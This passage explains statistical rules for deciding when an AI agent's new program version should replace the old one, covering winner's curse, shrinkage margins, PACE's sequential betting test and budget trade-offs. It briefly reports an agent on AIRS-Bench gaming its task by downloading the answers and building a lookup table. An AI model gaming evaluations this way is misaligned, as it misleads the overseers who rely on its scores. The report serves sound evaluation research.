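The two explanations also overlap, because keeping a version that scored well only because its split was easy is a case of the winner's curse. By the definition in Section 1, a search that does this has overfitted through luck. *AIRA2* is evidence against tailoring as the cause, at least with this much compute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem in longer searches.

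Reliable scoring doesn't guarantee that the winning solution is legitimate either. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on 11. When the researchers read the code, they found problems in all but six of those solutions. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from the internet and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0 against a published best of 0.78. Someone should therefore read the leading version's code before the company installs it.

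### Six rules for keeping a version

| Rule | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Keep whichever version scores highest. | No extra scoring, but noise lets harmful changes through. |
| Margin | Switch only if the new version leads by a set number of points. | No extra scoring, but real gains below the margin are lost. |
| Shrinkage | Pull each score towards the group average, and switch if the estimated gain is still positive. | Pilot runs to learn how good changes usually are. |
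| Shortlist and confirm | Score the top few versions on fresh cases and keep the best. | Fresh cases, each scored once per finalist. |
| Sequential test | Compare old and new case by case, and stop once the evidence is strong enough. | Often fewer cases than a full comparison, but small gains are lost. |
| Old version by default | Switch only if the new version meets a standard set in advance. | Real improvements arrive late or never. |

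The right margin depends on how good the agent's proposals usually are. Let a be the average true gain of a proposed change, s the standard deviation of the true gains, and e the standard deviation of the error in a measured gain. If the errors are independent and both distributions are normal, the best estimate of a change's true gain is:

estimated gain = (a × e² + measured gain × s²) / (e² + s²)

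This is positive only if the measured gain exceeds:

margin = −a × e² / s²

Hu and Tang give this margin as the threshold that maximizes the expected improvement from a single decision. Suppose the average change to the pump program lowers accuracy by 3 points, the true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the old and new programs disagree on 15% of logs. The margin is then 5.6 points on 200 logs and 0.6 points on 2,000. If the average change has no effect on accuracy, the margin is zero and the best rule is to keep the version with the highest score.

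A one-sided significance test at the 5% level would require a lead of about 4.5 points on 200 logs and 1.4 on 2,000. The lead a significance test requires does not depend on how good the agent's changes usually are. The test is therefore stricter than necessary when most changes are good, and can be too lenient when nearly all are bad.

Favouring the old version makes most sense when failures are rare and serious. If the current program has processed 100,000 logs without missing a bursting pump, and someone would have noticed a miss, the rule of three from Section 7 puts its failure rate below 0.003%. A new program that missed nothing in 2,000 logs could still have a failure rate of 0.15%. A 2-point gain in accuracy may not justify that risk.

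### PACE's sequential test

PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets that the new version is better:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same case, and skip the case if both are right or both are wrong.
3. If only the new version is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the old one is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Adopt the new version as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, keep the old one.

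Eight wins in a row are enough to adopt the new version. As with the bets in Section 7, if the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is at most 5%, so the test can stop early.

Shawn tested the method on small Qwen models that revised their own prompts. The same 40 problems were used to select changes in every round, and 120 others were used to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction. The greedy rule accepted at least three changes per run on average, and 30 to 42% of them failed to raise accuracy on the 120 problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction and evaluated about 18% fewer problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but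 with five runs, chance could explain the difference.

Gains this large are easy to detect, and an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of cases led to equally good decisions. When Shawn used a milder instruction, whose removal added about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of those points on average and the greedy rule gained all 18.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of which brought no measured improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy hardly changed. Hu and Tang saw similar damage from the greedy rule in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones. In the pre-registered runs, the stricter rules they tested did not beat the greedy rule over whole searches (Section 2).

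The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 useless changes could still accept about five. Hu and Tang add that such a guarantee holds only for a candidate fixed in advance and tested on fresh cases. Picking the best of several candidates first, or reusing the cases in every round, violates these conditions.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose the program in use scored 70% on the 200 logs, and the agent's four new versions scored 73%, 70%, 68% and 67%. Under the highest-score rule, the company installs the version that scored 73%.

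For shrinkage, the company needs the same figures as for the margin. Pilot runs put the average true gain at −3 points and the standard deviation of the true gains at 2. Assume also that half of the error variance is shared by all four versions, because the company compares them with the same old program. Hu and Tang's formula then has three terms:

estimated gain = a + h × (lead over the four versions' average) + k × (the four versions' average gain − a)

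Here h is 0.52, the shrinkage factor from Section 2. The factor k is only 0.18, because an unlucky score for the old program would raise all four measured gains together. The leading version is 3.5 points above the group's average, and the average measured gain is −0.5 points:

−3 + 1.81 + 0.44 = −0.75

The company keeps the old program. If the average true gain were −1 point, the same scores would give an estimate of +0.9, and the company would switch. The pilot runs therefore matter as much as the scores. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the four versions, since it pulls them all towards the same average by the same factor. It can change only whether the best of them is estimated to beat the old program.

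Suppose the leading version and the old program disagree on 30 logs, and the leading version wins 18 and loses 12. Under PACE, the wealth after all 30 is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5¹² = 0.36, far below 20. The company keeps the old program, unless the leading version's wins came early enough for the wealth to reach 20 along the way.

More logs might not change this decision. When PACE bets half its wealth each time, the wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Program B in Section 5 is truly 2 points better than A but wins only 57%, so its wealth would tend towards zero however many logs the company used. If PACE bet 13% each time instead, B's wealth would typically reach 20 after about 2,200 logs. The bet size should therefore match the size of gain the company hopes to find.

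### More cases or more versions?

On a fixed budget, the company can score many versions on a few logs each or a few versions on many logs. Suppose it can afford 4,000 scored answers, and that the versions vary as in the example above. By the formulas in Section 2, the version with the highest score should compare with the average version as follows:

| Versions | Logs per version | True advantage | Overstatement |
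|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 200 | 2.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 100 | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 40 | 2.1 points | 9.9 points |

Testing 20 versions on 200 logs each gives the best choice, but almost half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck, so the company needs to use other logs to measure the figure it reports. The quality of the choice hardly changes between 10 and 40 versions, so the exact balance between the number of versions and the logs per version isn't critical.

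The calculation assumes that each version is an independent attempt, but agents usually build on their earlier work. In *AIRA2*, eight workers that started from scratch each time reached a percentile rank of 65.2 after 72 hours. When they could build on each other's versions, they reached 76.0. Extra search can therefore help more than the table suggests, if the scores are reliable. Extending the search from 24 to 72 hours added 4.2 points with the fixed scoring procedure but nothing without it.

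Extra search adds less when the agent finds most of the improvement in the first round. When Li's agents tuned the settings for training a small language model, the first round raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 points and the second by only 0.3 to 0.5, or three to five cases out of 1,000. Li also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version in order to explore, and running several agents in parallel. Neither beat the greedy rule, and both needed two to three times as many evaluations. The comparisons are small, though. On a cancer-diagnosis task, the greedy rule beat simulated annealing by 1.8 points, or about two of the 114 test cases, with three runs of each.

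*FML-bench* (2026) similarly reports that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search across 18 machine-learning research tasks, and that agents that used more compute did not do significantly better. Greedy search tended to work well when there were many improvements to find, and broader search tended to work well when there were few.

Some systems avoid a fixed division by testing promising versions on more cases. GEPA, for example, tries each new prompt on a small batch before scoring it on the full validation set. The company could score a hundred versions on 20 logs each, then use the other 2,000 answers to score the best ten on 200 new logs each.

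### Using the held-out set to choose

Suppose the company uses 1,000 of its locked logs to choose among three finalists. Those logs are now a selection set, but the bias in the winner's score is small. It averages about 0.7 points if the finalists are equally good and their scores vary as before. The other 1,000 logs can still give an unbiased score, as long as the company doesn't change its choice after seeing that score.

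If the company doesn't need a precise figure, it could use all 2,000 logs to choose. This makes the choice more reliable, and a correction for three candidates still gives a valid limit on the error. The bound in Section 3 gives a worst-case margin on 2,000 logs of 3.0 points for one program fixed in advance and 3.5 points for the best of three.

Reusing the logs widens the margin. If the agent learns which finalist won, writes three more and repeats this for ten rounds, there are 3¹⁰ possible sequences of winners and the margin grows to 6.1 points. A program much worse than the old one can still be detected from the logs, but a gain of 2 or 3 points can't be confirmed.

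The company can replace the used logs with new ones as its pumps keep running. But if engineers inspect only the pumps the program flags, the new logs will record no missed faults, and the program will look better than it is. The engineers would also have to inspect a random sample of the pumps it does not flag.
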